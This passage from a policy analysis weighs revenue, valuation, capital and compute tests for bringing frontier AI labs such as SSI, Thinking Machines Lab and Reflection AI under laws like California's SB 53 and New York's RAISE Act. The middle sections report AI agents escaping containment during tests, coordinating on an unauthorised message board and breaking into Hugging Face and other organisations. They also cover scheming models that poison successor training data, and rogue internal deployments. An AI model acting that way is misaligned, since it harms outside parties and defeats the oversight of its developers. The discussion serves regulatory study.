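The Digital Markets Act deals with such swings partly by averaging market value over a year. Prighter's *Recital 19* also calls for closer study of some companies whose value was once far below the threshold and has been unusually volatile. Averaging works well for a listed company but badly for a lab whose price changes in one jump. If Thinking Machines Lab were valued at $12 billion for the first eleven months of 2026 and closed its round on 1 December at a post-money valuation of $45 billion, its average for the year would be $14.75 billion. A law with a $20 billion threshold and a calendar-year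 average would not cover the lab until January 2028.

### Whether a valuation test would work

A valuation, like a takeover price, reflects expected profit, so it is only loosely related to capability. The main strength of a valuation test is that it can cover a lab early, because investors often pay for a lab's chips before it trains anything. To keep that advantage, a law would have to use the latest valuation rather than a yearly average.

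A lab can easily work out its status if the law refers to the post-money valuation of its last funding round, which is in its own contracts. "Fair market value" is harder to apply. American start-ups that give employees share options usually hire an outside appraiser to value their common shares at least once a year, for tax reasons. A law could use these appraisals to update the valuation between rounds, but companies generally want them to be low because that makes the options cheaper for employees.

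A regulator could check a funding round against the investors' copies of the contract, but the public has less information. An American company that raises money privately usually has to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission how much it raised, but not at what valuation. Reporters therefore depend on unnamed sources, and the figures they print may mix pre-money and post-money values.

A lab can manipulate its valuation to stay below a threshold, but doing so is expensive. If the threshold is $10 billion, a lab that needs $2 billion could sell shares at a post-money valuation of $9.9 billion instead of $12 billion. The new investors would then get about 20.2 per cent of the company instead of 16.7 per cent. The extra 3.5 percentage points would cost the existing owners about $420 million at the higher valuation, enough to cover 42 years of compliance at $10 million a year.

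A lab could keep its official valuation down more cheaply by not setting a share price. Start-ups often borrow from investors through notes that turn into shares at the next funding round, and a lab could raise billions this way while its valuation stayed at an old, lower figure. It could also sell common shares, which would fetch a lower price because they lack the protections investors usually get. A law could count notes as if they had already become shares, but someone would still have to decide the conversion price.

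The Digital Markets Act suggests a partial solution to both problems, because its thresholds create only a presumption. Under a similar safety law, Sierra could show that it had trained no large model, and a regulator could investigate DeepSeek or a lab funded by notes even though neither had a current valuation. The regulator would first have to know that the lab existed and have reason to suspect its models were powerful.

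## Whether a lab without products poses less catastrophic risk

A revenue test leaves out Safe Superintelligence (SSI) because SSI sells nothing, but that is a flaw only if SSI could cause the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent. One could defend the omission by arguing that catastrophic harm comes from people outside a lab using its models, so a lab without products, which has no outside users, poses little risk until it starts selling.

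A lab without products poses less risk of misuse by customers, which is one major danger. But a thief can steal a model that a lab has never released, and in 2026 unreleased models broke into other organisations' computers. California's SB 53 includes two duties that could give warning of such risks, but neither applies to a lab that doesn't sell or release its models.

### Cars and pathogens

The argument works well for most products. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the examples of crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The main danger from such products is to the customer, so regulators can wait until the maker is ready to sell. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that American and European AI laws are often based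 on similar assumptions, namely that development ends before use begins, that risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties should start when a product enters the market.

METR likens a powerful model to a dangerous pathogen. Governments require strong security from laboratories that study such pathogens, whether or not they sell anything, because the material can harm people who never chose to go near it. The comparison applies only to powerful models, since a weak chatbot doesn't need that kind of security. But how powerful a model is has little to do with whether it is for sale.

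Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Only deployment requires giving the model to someone else, so a lab that has released no products can still pose such a risk.

A lab with no sales may also have outside users. Reflection AI published the weights of its model Beam, so anyone can run it without paying. SSI may have let investors try a model privately. Someone who stole SSI's weights would also be an outside user, but SSI could not hold them to terms of service or cut off their access by closing an account.

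The table sets out six ways a lab's model could lead to a catastrophe.

| Route to harm | Does it need a release? | Effect of having no products |
|---|---|---|
| A customer misuses the model | Yes | Removes the danger for as long as nobody outside has access |
| Someone steals the weights | No | Fewer ways in, but possibly fewer people guarding them |
| A model acts against instructions inside the company | No | No outside users to notice and report strange behaviour |
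| AI speeds up the lab's own research unseen | No | More computing left over for research |
| A few insiders gain great power | No | Fewer outsiders know what the insiders have |
| A first release comes suddenly | Yes | Less experience with earlier models to learn from |

### Harm that starts inside the company

A thief needs only a copy of the model's weights. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, is about two terabytes and would take a little over four hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. METR points out that the risk of theft is harder to undo than the others. A company can withdraw a model from customers or stop its own staff from using it, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as the company keeps them.

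A model can also cause harm during internal deployment, when its developer's own staff use it before or without any release. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which researchers use because they comply with any request, including harmful ones. Internal models may also be able to read private code, change experiments and start training runs, which a public chatbot cannot do on its developer's computers.

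The main worry in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), is "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a lab used such a model to help build the next one, the problem could spread. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists some ways this could happen, such as the model distorting safety research, hiding weaknesses in code and poisoning its successor's training data. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some of their account is speculative, because outsiders know so little about how labs use their own models.

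Some of the best evidence on this comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but not one that would be hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

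Each company could leave the exercise without anyone being told, and METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgements. No small lab took part, so there is no comparable assessment of SSI.

Automated research is a less direct danger. If models do much of the work of designing better models, a lab could become far more capable before anyone outside noticed. Stix and colleagues argue that this gives labs a reason to keep their best models to themselves, since the models may be worth more for research than as products. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported its staff were on average four times as productive with one of its internal models. That figure is self-reported, and progress may not speed up as much as staff productivity.

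Having no products may help a lab's research, because none of its computing goes to serving customers. A company that spent $2 billion a year on computing but used 60 per cent of it for customers would have $800 million of computing left for research, the same as a company that spent $800 million and had no customers. Ilya Sutskever, SSI's co-founder, made a similar point in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that the gap between SSI and its larger rivals was much smaller if one counted only what they had left for research.

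Stix and colleagues also warn that a company with a large secret lead could gain enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions. This is the most speculative of the six routes, and SB 53 barely addresses it, whatever the lab's size. The act covers mass casualties or very costly damage caused by a weapon, a model acting without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control. A few executives who used an obedient model to gain power might not cause any such harm. A small lab has fewer employees who could object or alert the authorities, though it may also be less able to use a powerful model to gain political influence.

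### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's case was much larger. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that several models got past the controls that kept them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests in July, which were run with reduced safeguards. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

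About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They were trying to find a way past a common hacking test.

*OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that most of the activity in the breach came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's sales and customers therefore played almost no part in it. A company with no revenue could have built the same model, run the same tests and made the same mistakes.

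OpenAI had some warning, as the behaviour had appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided to let the test continue.

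Anthropic then reviewed its own records of more than 141,000 test runs, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. One of the three models was an internal research model, and the earliest case dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. All three models wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation, so these cases are better evidence of poor containment than of models with harmful goals.

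Neither company's incident is known to have injured anyone, and both fell far short of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. But they show that an unreleased model can harm people outside the company.

The three cases are much weaker evidence of how likely such an incident is at a small lab. Anthropic found about one incident for every 47,000 runs. At that rate, a lab that did 5,000 similar runs would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one incident. But three cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the chance depends heavily on how good the model is at hacking and how well the lab has isolated the test. A lab with a weaker model, or one that never tested hacking, might face almost no risk of this kind.

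A small lab might also be slower to notice an incident. OpenAI had a monitoring tool and staff on call, but still let the test continue. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, about three months after its own earliest incident. A lab of 50 people may not have anyone free to read thousands of test records, so the lack of reported incidents at small labs is weak evidence that there have been none.

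Outsiders would also find it harder to investigate. OpenAI let three researchers investigate the incident on its premises for a total of six days (METR, 2026). SB 53 would not require SSI, or even a large developer, to give such access.

### What a lab avoids by not selling

Keeping a model private makes it safer in important ways. Nobody can ask SSI's model for help with a weapon unless SSI gives them access or they steal the model. Criminals have many more chances to get around a model's safeguards when millions of people can use it. METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers. If SSI and OpenAI had identical models and security, SSI's model would almost certainly be less dangerous.

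A lab without products also has no public service for hackers to probe, and few outsiders know what it has that is worth stealing. METR acknowledges that secrecy provides some security. A small staff may help too. If each person with access to a model's weights had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of helping a thief, the yearly risk would be about 5 per cent with 50 such people and 63 per cent with 1,000. But a large company can also limit access to 50 people, and can afford a bigger security team to watch them.

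SSI's founders have emphasised another advantage, which is that a lab without products has no launch dates to meet. When they announced the company in June 2024, they said its business model would protect its work on safety and security from short-term commercial pressure. A company with customers may cut a test short because a competitor is about to release something.

According to Stix and colleagues, companies test and restrict models before a public release partly because customers want reliable products and a scandal would damage the company's reputation. These incentives are weaker for a model that only employees use, so a lab without products may have less reason to test and restrict its models. SSI's founders say they care about safety, but lawmakers cannot assume that every lab without products has similar founders.

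Finally, a lab without products may have weaker models. SSI has published no test results, and a lab with no customers can't learn from them about its model's mistakes. If its models are weak, it makes sense to exempt it based on a measure of the models, such as compute or test results, because low revenue would exempt it even if its models were the best in the world.

### Safe Superintelligence's plan for its first release

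Stix and colleagues quote SSI's founding announcement, which described the company as the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They infer that SSI would very likely keep every earlier model to itself, including any that other people might consider as capable as a human.

Under that plan, the first SSI model the public used would also be the most powerful one. OpenAI's users had years to find faults in its weaker models before it released stronger ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release and restricted access among the strategies developers can match to different levels of risk. A lab that doesn't release weaker models first has to rely on its own tests to predict what millions of people will do with a powerful one.

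By November 2025 Sutskever was less committed to the plan. He told Patel that it still had a lot of merit because it kept the company out of day-to-day competition. But he said SSI might change it, because building superintelligence might take a long time and because there was value in people seeing powerful AI at work in the world. He had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance. Even with a straight shot, he expected SSI to release the result in stages.

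Sutskever's remarks are compatible with two very different approaches, releasing one very powerful model in stages or releasing a series of models that become more powerful over time. In the first case, SSI might give its superintelligence to 100 people, then 10,000, then everyone. It could stop if something went wrong, but the first 100 people would already have access to a superintelligence. In the second case, SSI and everyone else would learn from mistakes made with much weaker models.

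If SSI releases an ordinary model first, as rumours in August 2026 suggested it might, the danger of a sudden first release will be much smaller. The risks inside the company will remain, because SSI could still keep its strongest model unreleased.

### The double gap in SB 53

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to provide a transparency report only when it releases a model, and summaries of risk from internal use only if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue. A lab that neither sells nor releases anything therefore has to provide neither. The table shows what a frontier developer must provide in each case.

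| | Model released | Model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | Public report with basic facts and risk assessments; confidential summaries on internal use | Confidential summaries on internal use |
| Revenue of $500 million or less | Public report with basic facts only | Neither |

The lack of a product can justify only part of this exemption. It makes sense not to require a report for outside users from a lab that has none. But the summaries cover internal use, where a lab like SSI would pose most of its risk. Low revenue exempts such a lab from the summaries too, even though they are the requirement most relevant to a lab without products.

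In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment", and gave this as a reason for the confidential summaries, since transparency reports cover only released models. The legislature reserved the stricter duties for companies with high sales because they have more resources, which affects whether they can afford to comply, not where the danger arises. An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal models public, but the legislature chose the summaries instead.

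The act requires developers to publish basic information about a model even before they have any revenue, but only if they release the model. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) counts this requirement in the act's favour. Because a developer may file the report at the same time as the release, SSI could train a model above the compute threshold, use it for two years and publish the information only on the day of the launch.

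The duty to report critical safety incidents does apply to SSI if it is a frontier developer, but it is a poor substitute for a warning because all but one type of incident must involve actual harm. Loss of control and theft of weights, for example, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

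It is unclear whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face would qualify. OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception, so that exception might not apply. But lawyers could argue over whether using an unauthorised message board is deceptive and whether it made a catastrophe more likely. If such an attack did not qualify, a small lab could have the same incident and never tell the state.

To close the gap, the legislature would have to extend the summaries to every frontier developer and also require each one to assess the risk from internal use of its models. The act requires a summary of "any assessment" of that risk, but only large developers must have a framework for making such assessments. A small lab that had never assessed its internal models would therefore have nothing to summarise.

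Reporting on internal models need not be a huge burden for a small lab. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions about these models, such as how long they run without human guidance, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, and how many employees have access. A lab of 50 people could answer several of these in an afternoon. Testing whether a model can fool its monitors would take much longer, and a small lab would have the best case for extra time or outside help with that work.

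Even a well-designed duty would depend on the state knowing which labs it applies to. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, in which regulators need information about a lab's computing and models to show that the law covers it, but cannot demand that information until they have shown this. Unlike SB 53, New York's RAISE Act has a register of developers, but only large developers must join it, so it would not list SSI.

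The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let officials request code, training data and weights from a developer whether or not it had released a model, but they would still have to know which developers to ask. Kwon and Casper also point out that the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a model that the developer keeps in-house.

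European law may go further and impose duties on a lab that has released nothing. Kwon and Casper argue that a general-purpose model can count as being on the EU market once its developer builds it into a system and starts using that system itself. They also think that using AI to speed up commercial AI development does not qualify for the EU AI Act's exemption for scientific research. This reading is untested, and it would do little to cover SSI, whose known offices are outside the EU, in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

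### Labs that give their models away

The no-product argument does not apply to Thinking Machines Lab or Reflection AI, because both have released models. Both labs have little revenue, partly because of how they release their models. A company that publishes a model's weights may earn nothing from most of the people who use it, so its revenue could stay low even if the model spread to millions of people.

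Publishing a model's weights removes the risk of theft and lets independent researchers examine the model for faults. But it increases other risks, because users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and the developer cannot see what they do with it. If OpenAI discovers that criminals are misusing one of its models, it can close their accounts or withdraw the model, whereas Reflection cannot recall the copies of Beam that people have already downloaded.

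Under SB 53, publishing weights counts as deployment, because the act's definition includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. The two labs would therefore have to publish a transparency report for any open-weight model above the compute threshold. Inkling and Beam are very probably below it, but Reflection's next model might not be. If that model crosses the threshold while Reflection's revenue is still low, the lab will have to publish basic facts about it but no assessment of catastrophic risk, even though it could never withdraw the weights once they were published.

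## Capital raised and compute contracts as signs of frontier ambition

Reflection AI's fundraising and its contracts for computing capacity became public before it had released anything, whereas its sales don't indicate that a new model is coming. Capital raised, the money investors have paid in, shows whether a lab can afford to train a large model. A compute contract is better evidence that the lab intends to train one, if it commits the lab to pay. Many of the largest figures in the news are weaker evidence than either, because they describe funding rounds that have not closed or chips that nobody has bought.

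### How early capital gives a warning

In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, announced that he was leaving to found a lab called Discovery Loop. By December it had 43 staff and had raised $1.2 billion in seed funding, according to UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. The company says it has run more than 5,000 automated cycles in which AI agents worked on improving its models and infrastructure. It is very unlikely to have had $500 million in revenue in 2026, so the revenue test in California's SB 53 will keep it out of the upper tier throughout 2027 unless a large company controls it.

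A threshold of $1 billion in total capital would have covered Discovery Loop as soon as the round closed. It would have covered Safe Superintelligence (SSI) from September 2024, and Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection from 2025. OpenAI would have met it in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than three years before the release of GPT-4. The threshold is illustrative, but $1 billion would pay for about seven training runs of 10^26 operations at $140 million each.

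Total capital raised never falls, so it is a poor guide to what an older lab can still afford. A lab that raised $1 billion would stay over the threshold even after spending it all. That is the right result if the money went into a powerful model, but not if it went into a failed product. A law could count only the last two or three years of fundraising, but it would then miss a lab that trained its model early and raised nothing more.

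### What Form D discloses

American companies can sell shares privately without registering them with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually under Rule 506 of its Regulation D. A company that uses this rule must file a short public notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The date of first sale is the day the first investor is irrevocably committed to invest, even if the money arrives later.

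The notice lists the company, its executives and directors, the type of security, the size of the offering, the amount sold so far and the number of investors. The company must also either choose a revenue band or decline to answer. The top band is "over $100 million", so labs with sales of $110 million and $900 million would tick the same box.

Form D leaves out the valuation, what each investor paid, and whether they paid in cash. It also omits spending plans, except for payments to the company's executives, directors and promoters. A regulator could use it to find a lab that had raised $2 billion, but would have to ask the lab how it planned to spend the money.

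The figures can also go out of date. Suppose that Larch, the invented lab, offers $2 billion in shares and an investor commits to the first $500 million on 1 June. Larch must file a notice by 16 June showing $500 million sold and $1.5 billion remaining. If it sells the rest in September, it does not have to correct those figures. It would have to file an annual update only if it were still selling shares a year later, so the public record might permanently show only a quarter of the money raised.

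Some companies file no federal notice of their private sales because they rely on a more general exemption in the Securities Act that doesn't require one. Companies that use the Rule 506 exemption usually keep it even if they fail to file. California requires its own notice of most private share sales to investors in the state, which could reveal some of the sales missing from federal filings. Very few companies raise $1 billion at once, so an official could check all the notices for sales of that size by hand and write to each company.

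### Loans, cloud credit and money from suppliers

A lab can also obtain computing capacity without selling shares. An ordinary bank loan is generally not a security, so it requires no Form D. Alternatively, lenders can fund a separate company that buys chips and rents them to the lab. xAI reportedly planned such an arrangement in October 2025, with up to $12.5 billion of debt. The lab can use the chips, but the debt would not appear in a count of the capital it had raised.

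Investors sometimes provide computing instead of cash. Much of the $10 billion that Microsoft agreed to invest in OpenAI in 2023 was reportedly credit on Microsoft's cloud service. Legislators writing a law based on capital would have to decide whether to count such credit. There is a good case for counting it, because a lab can spend it only on computing and not on salaries or offices, although some of that computing may go to serving customers.

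Nvidia's investments complicate the accounting. It put $800 million into Reflection, which agreed to pay SpaceX to use Nvidia chips that SpaceX had bought. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) describes Nvidia as being on both sides of the trade. Nvidia's $800 million would cover a little over five months of Reflection's payments.

Circular financing of this kind distorts a lab's valuation, but it makes capital raised only somewhat less reliable as a measure of risk, because a chip provides the same computing power whether the investor who funded it believed in the lab or just wanted a customer. The main danger is counting the same dollar twice, once as capital and again as a compute contract.

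Nvidia might be able to give a regulator better figures than press reports do, because it knows how much it has invested in all three labs and what it has agreed to supply to SSI and Thinking Machines Lab. But it would not necessarily know how a lab used chips that SpaceX owned.

### Robot makers and labs with rich parents

The amount of capital a company has raised does not show what it builds. FieldAI, which makes software for robots, raised $700 million at a valuation of $10 billion, according to an October headline in Benzinga, *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Startup FieldAI Hits $10 Billion Valuation After $700 Million Raise* (2026). Together with the $405 million it announced in 2025, that would put it over the $1 billion threshold. The chipmaker Cerebras, which raised $1.1 billion in September 2025, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which raised $2.3 billion two months later, would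 also exceed it. A capital test therefore needs a compute condition as much as a revenue test does.

The compute condition would not help with labs that have no funding rounds of their own. xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. In the first half of that year, SpaceX (2026) spent $4.6 billion on AI research and development and $23.6 billion on AI equipment and buildings, and xAI did not have to sell any shares to fund this. An affiliates rule would solve the problem by counting the $85.7 billion that SpaceX raised when it listed on the stock market. xAI would then be over the threshold partly because of investors' interest in SpaceX's rocket business, much as Starlink's sales help it meet SB 53's revenue test.

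DeepSeek is a harder case for a capital test because its founder's hedge fund supported it. The Daily Upside reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek was close to raising at least 80 billion yuan, about $12 billion. The test would cover it only after that round, well over a year after its models became famous.

### Reflection AI's contract with SpaceX

Reflection announced in June 2026 that it would rent capacity in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre. Under the terms in Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), Reflection pays $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 through 2029, which over 42 months comes to the widely reported total of $6.3 billion.

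Reflection's known capital, the $2 billion it raised in 2025, is less than a third of that. The lab had about 230 staff in July, according to FutureSearch. If each cost $500,000 a year, payroll would add nearly $10 million a month, and the $2 billion would last until about July 2027. This assumes that Reflection had spent none of it before the contract began, had no revenue and paid nothing to its other suppliers. If the pending $2.5 billion round closed, the money would last until late 2028, about a year before the contract ends. Reflection can therefore complete the contract only with further funding or large sales.

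Reflection does not have to complete the contract. The contract is not public, but Channel NewsAsia's *AI startup Reflection signs computing power deal with SpaceX* (2026) repeats a CNBC report, based on documents, that either side can end it with 90 days' notice after the first three months. If those months began on 1 July, the firm commitment at the start was about six months, or $900 million. From 1 October, it covered only the next 90 days, or $450 million, about 7 per cent of the headline figure. Turing Post more carefully describes the contract as worth "up to" $6.3 billion.

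SpaceX's larger customers have similar terms. In *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a commentary on the company's filings, Cape Fear Advisors calculated how much of each contract was firm. The table adds Reflection, calculated the same way.

| Customer | Monthly payment | Total if the contract runs to its end | Firm commitment at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | Nearly $45 billion | About $3.8 billion |
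| Google | $920 million | About $30 billion | About $5.5 billion |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | $6.3 billion | About $0.9 billion |

SpaceX reported $14.1 billion in "contracted sales" from several computing agreements in the second quarter of 2026, counting only the period in which neither side can cancel. The three contracts above have a combined headline value of about $81 billion, so by this measure too, at most about a sixth of that was firm. The $14.1 billion is larger than the $10.2 billion in the last column, perhaps because SpaceX had other customers. Elon Musk has also described Anthropic's contract as a 180-day lease, which would double Anthropic's firm commitment and explain most of the difference.

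Either party can use the cancellation clause. Musk wrote that he had told Anthropic "we might need it back" if computing became very scarce. A lab can therefore lose capacity it was counting on, and a regulator that relied on the headline figure would overestimate what the lab could train.

However, even the 90 days that Reflection cannot cancel may be enough for it to cross California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $8,400 per chip. At that price, Reflection's $150 million a month would rent about 18,000 chips. It used at most 10,500 for its first model, Beam. If the 18,000 chips ran at 40 per cent of the GB300's rated speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 64 days and cost about $320 million in rent. At the much slower pace implied by the estimate of Beam's pretraining, Reflection would need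 about 290 days and several more monthly payments.

Google's price works out at about $11.50 per chip per hour, which seems high. If Reflection pays less, it gets more chips and could finish sooner.

### A gigawatt for Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia aim to start deploying their planned gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems in early 2027, but their announcement omits the price and who will own the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, but Nvidia sells the chips, so an independent figure is useful.

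SpaceX's spending gives a rough estimate of the cost of a gigawatt of capacity. Its AI division had 0.4 gigawatts in mid-2025 and 1.4 gigawatts a year later. INDmoney's *How SpaceX’s AI Problem Became A $26B Google and Anthropic Deal* gives the division's capital spending for 2025 as $12.7 billion. SpaceX's accounts put $3.3 billion of this in the first half of the year, which leaves $9.4 billion for the second. Adding the $23.6 billion it spent in the first half of 2026 gives about $33 billion for one additional gigawatt.

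Some of that money paid for sites still under construction, so the finished gigawatt may have cost less. But SpaceX may have paid for part of that gigawatt before mid-2025, and Vera Rubin systems may cost more than the chips it bought. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, SpaceX spent $15.8 billion and added 0.4 gigawatts, or about $40 billion per gigawatt.

If Thinking Machines Lab's $5 billion round closes, its known capital of about $7 billion will pay for between an eighth and a fifth of a gigawatt. Renting a full gigawatt instead would use up nearly all of that capital in the first year, because an owner who wanted to recover even $33 billion over five years would have to charge $6.6 billion a year before electricity or profit.

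The full gigawatt therefore depends on future investors, or on another company agreeing to own the chips. The plan still matters, because even a tenth of a gigawatt, which might cost $3 billion to $6 billion to build, would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Thinking Machines Lab could therefore become a frontier developer under SB 53 with a tenth of the capacity it has announced.

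### From chips in use to press releases

The best evidence of frontier ambition is computing capacity that a lab is already using. Next is a contract it cannot cancel, then capacity it can take or refuse, and last an announcement with no known obligation. Reflection can cancel its contract with notice, so the months beyond the notice period are in effect optional capacity.

| Evidence | Example | What it supports | Who could verify it |
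|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in use | Reflection's 10,500 chips for Beam | The lab can run training on this scale now | The cloud provider, from usage and billing records |
| Binding contract | Reflection's next 90 days with SpaceX, $450 million | The lab expects to need the capacity and owes the money | Either party; auditors; sometimes a listed supplier's filings |
| Option or cancellable period | The rest of Reflection's $6.3 billion | The lab would like the capacity if it can pay | Anyone with access to the contract |
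| Announcement | Thinking Machines Lab's gigawatt; SSI's tenfold increase | The lab wants investors and recruits to think it will grow | Nobody, until a contract or delivery follows |

Filings by listed suppliers have already revealed one private lab's plans. In May 2026, Willison (2026) highlighted a passage in SpaceX's share-offering documents that disclosed Anthropic's monthly payments and the 90-day notice period. Anthropic's own accounts became public only five months later.

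Reflection is less likely to appear in such filings. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that provides a tenth or more of its revenue, though not necessarily by name. SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.58 billion, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). Three months of Reflection's payments come to $450 million, about 3 per cent of that. A small listed cloud company would have had to disclose the same payments, so how much the public learns about a lab depends partly on the size of its compute supplier. Nairametrics still listed Reflection among SpaceX's customers in October, after the first date on which either side could have given notice.

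A lab can also divide its work among suppliers. Channel NewsAsia reported in July 2026 that Reflection had signed a contract worth more than $1 billion with Nebius, another listed company. GMI Cloud says it also provides chips for Reflection's training, but gives no amount. Each supplier can confirm only its own share, so a regulator would need to ask all of them, or require the lab to list them, to work out the total.

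### Whether the money produced better models

There seems to be no systematic study of whether capital or contracted computing predicts the performance of new labs' models. The few available cases suggest a weak link. Arcee, the American company behind Trinity Large, had raised about $50 million, according to press reports. It trained the model on 2,048 chips, according to NVIDIA. Reflection had raised at least 40 times as much money and pretrained Beam on three times as many chips, but by the estimates above, Beam took only about two and a half times as much pretraining compute as Trinity Large.

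That comparison leaves out the computing used to generate synthetic training data for Arcee's model. The Decoder reports that other AI models generated more than 8 trillion of Trinity Large's 17 trillion training tokens. Including that computing would narrow the gap further. It would also make capital look like an even worse guide, because a small lab can benefit from computing that somebody else paid for.

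Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection had similar known capital when they released their models, but Inkling used more than three times as much pretraining compute as Beam. The table lists the labs' capital and published results.

| Model | Known capital raised before release | Estimated pretraining compute (FLOP) | Developer's own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | 1.1 × 10^25 | "Materially below frontier capabilities" in tests related to escaping human control |
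| Inkling 2 Small | $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | 4.6 × 10^24, if it used as many tokens as Inkling | 54.25 of 69 problems in writing fast code for chips; GPT-6 Astra, 63 |
| Beam | $2 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 80.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1; Kimi K3, 88.3 |

These results do not show which of the two labs is ahead, because they come from different tests and the developers ran or reported all of them. There are also too few of them to show a trend. Inkling 2 Small scored about 86 per cent as high as GPT-6 Astra on one task, and Beam scored about 91 per cent as high as Kimi K3 on another, but the tasks differ in difficulty and the rival models differ in ability.

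Comparing models on a single test is slightly more informative. Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, a day before Beam's weights came out. Marshall reports that neither model matched the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to the companies' own scores. Meta has far more money than Reflection or any Chinese start-up, so money alone did not determine the ranking.

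SSI has published no results, though it had raised about $3 billion before Nvidia's investment, more than the $2 billion that Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection each raised in 2025. Most of the capacity in the big contracts is also too recent to have affected the models in the table. Reflection's next model, which it reportedly plans to release in early 2027, will be a better test of what its contract with SpaceX bought.

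## Spending on compute and research as the legal trigger

A law could cover labs based on what they spend to build AI instead of what they sell. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI all pay for chips and researchers, whether or not they have customers. New York passed a law with a spending test in June 2025, then replaced the test with California's revenue condition in March 2026. A test of yearly research spending would probably cover SSI and Reflection long before a revenue test would. New York's spending test was much narrower and might have missed all three labs.

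### New York's original test

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, a "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A model could qualify as a frontier model in either of two ways:

- It took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the computing cost more than $100 million.
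- The developer made it by distilling a model of that kind, and the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

Distillation means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

The $100 million total mattered only for developers that had distilled models but never trained one of the first kind, because training a single model of that kind already cost more than $100 million. A lab that distilled other companies' frontier models at $6 million each would have become a large developer only after making 17 distilled models.

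Several summaries describe the $5 million rule differently. An AI Alliance campaign page opposing the act said the act applied to anyone who spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or a distilled one. The law firm Cooley also treats $5 million as part of the definition of a large developer. The confusion may come from an earlier draft, in which the New York State Senate included the figure in that definition alongside the $100 million total. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, described the signed act as having only the $100 million total.

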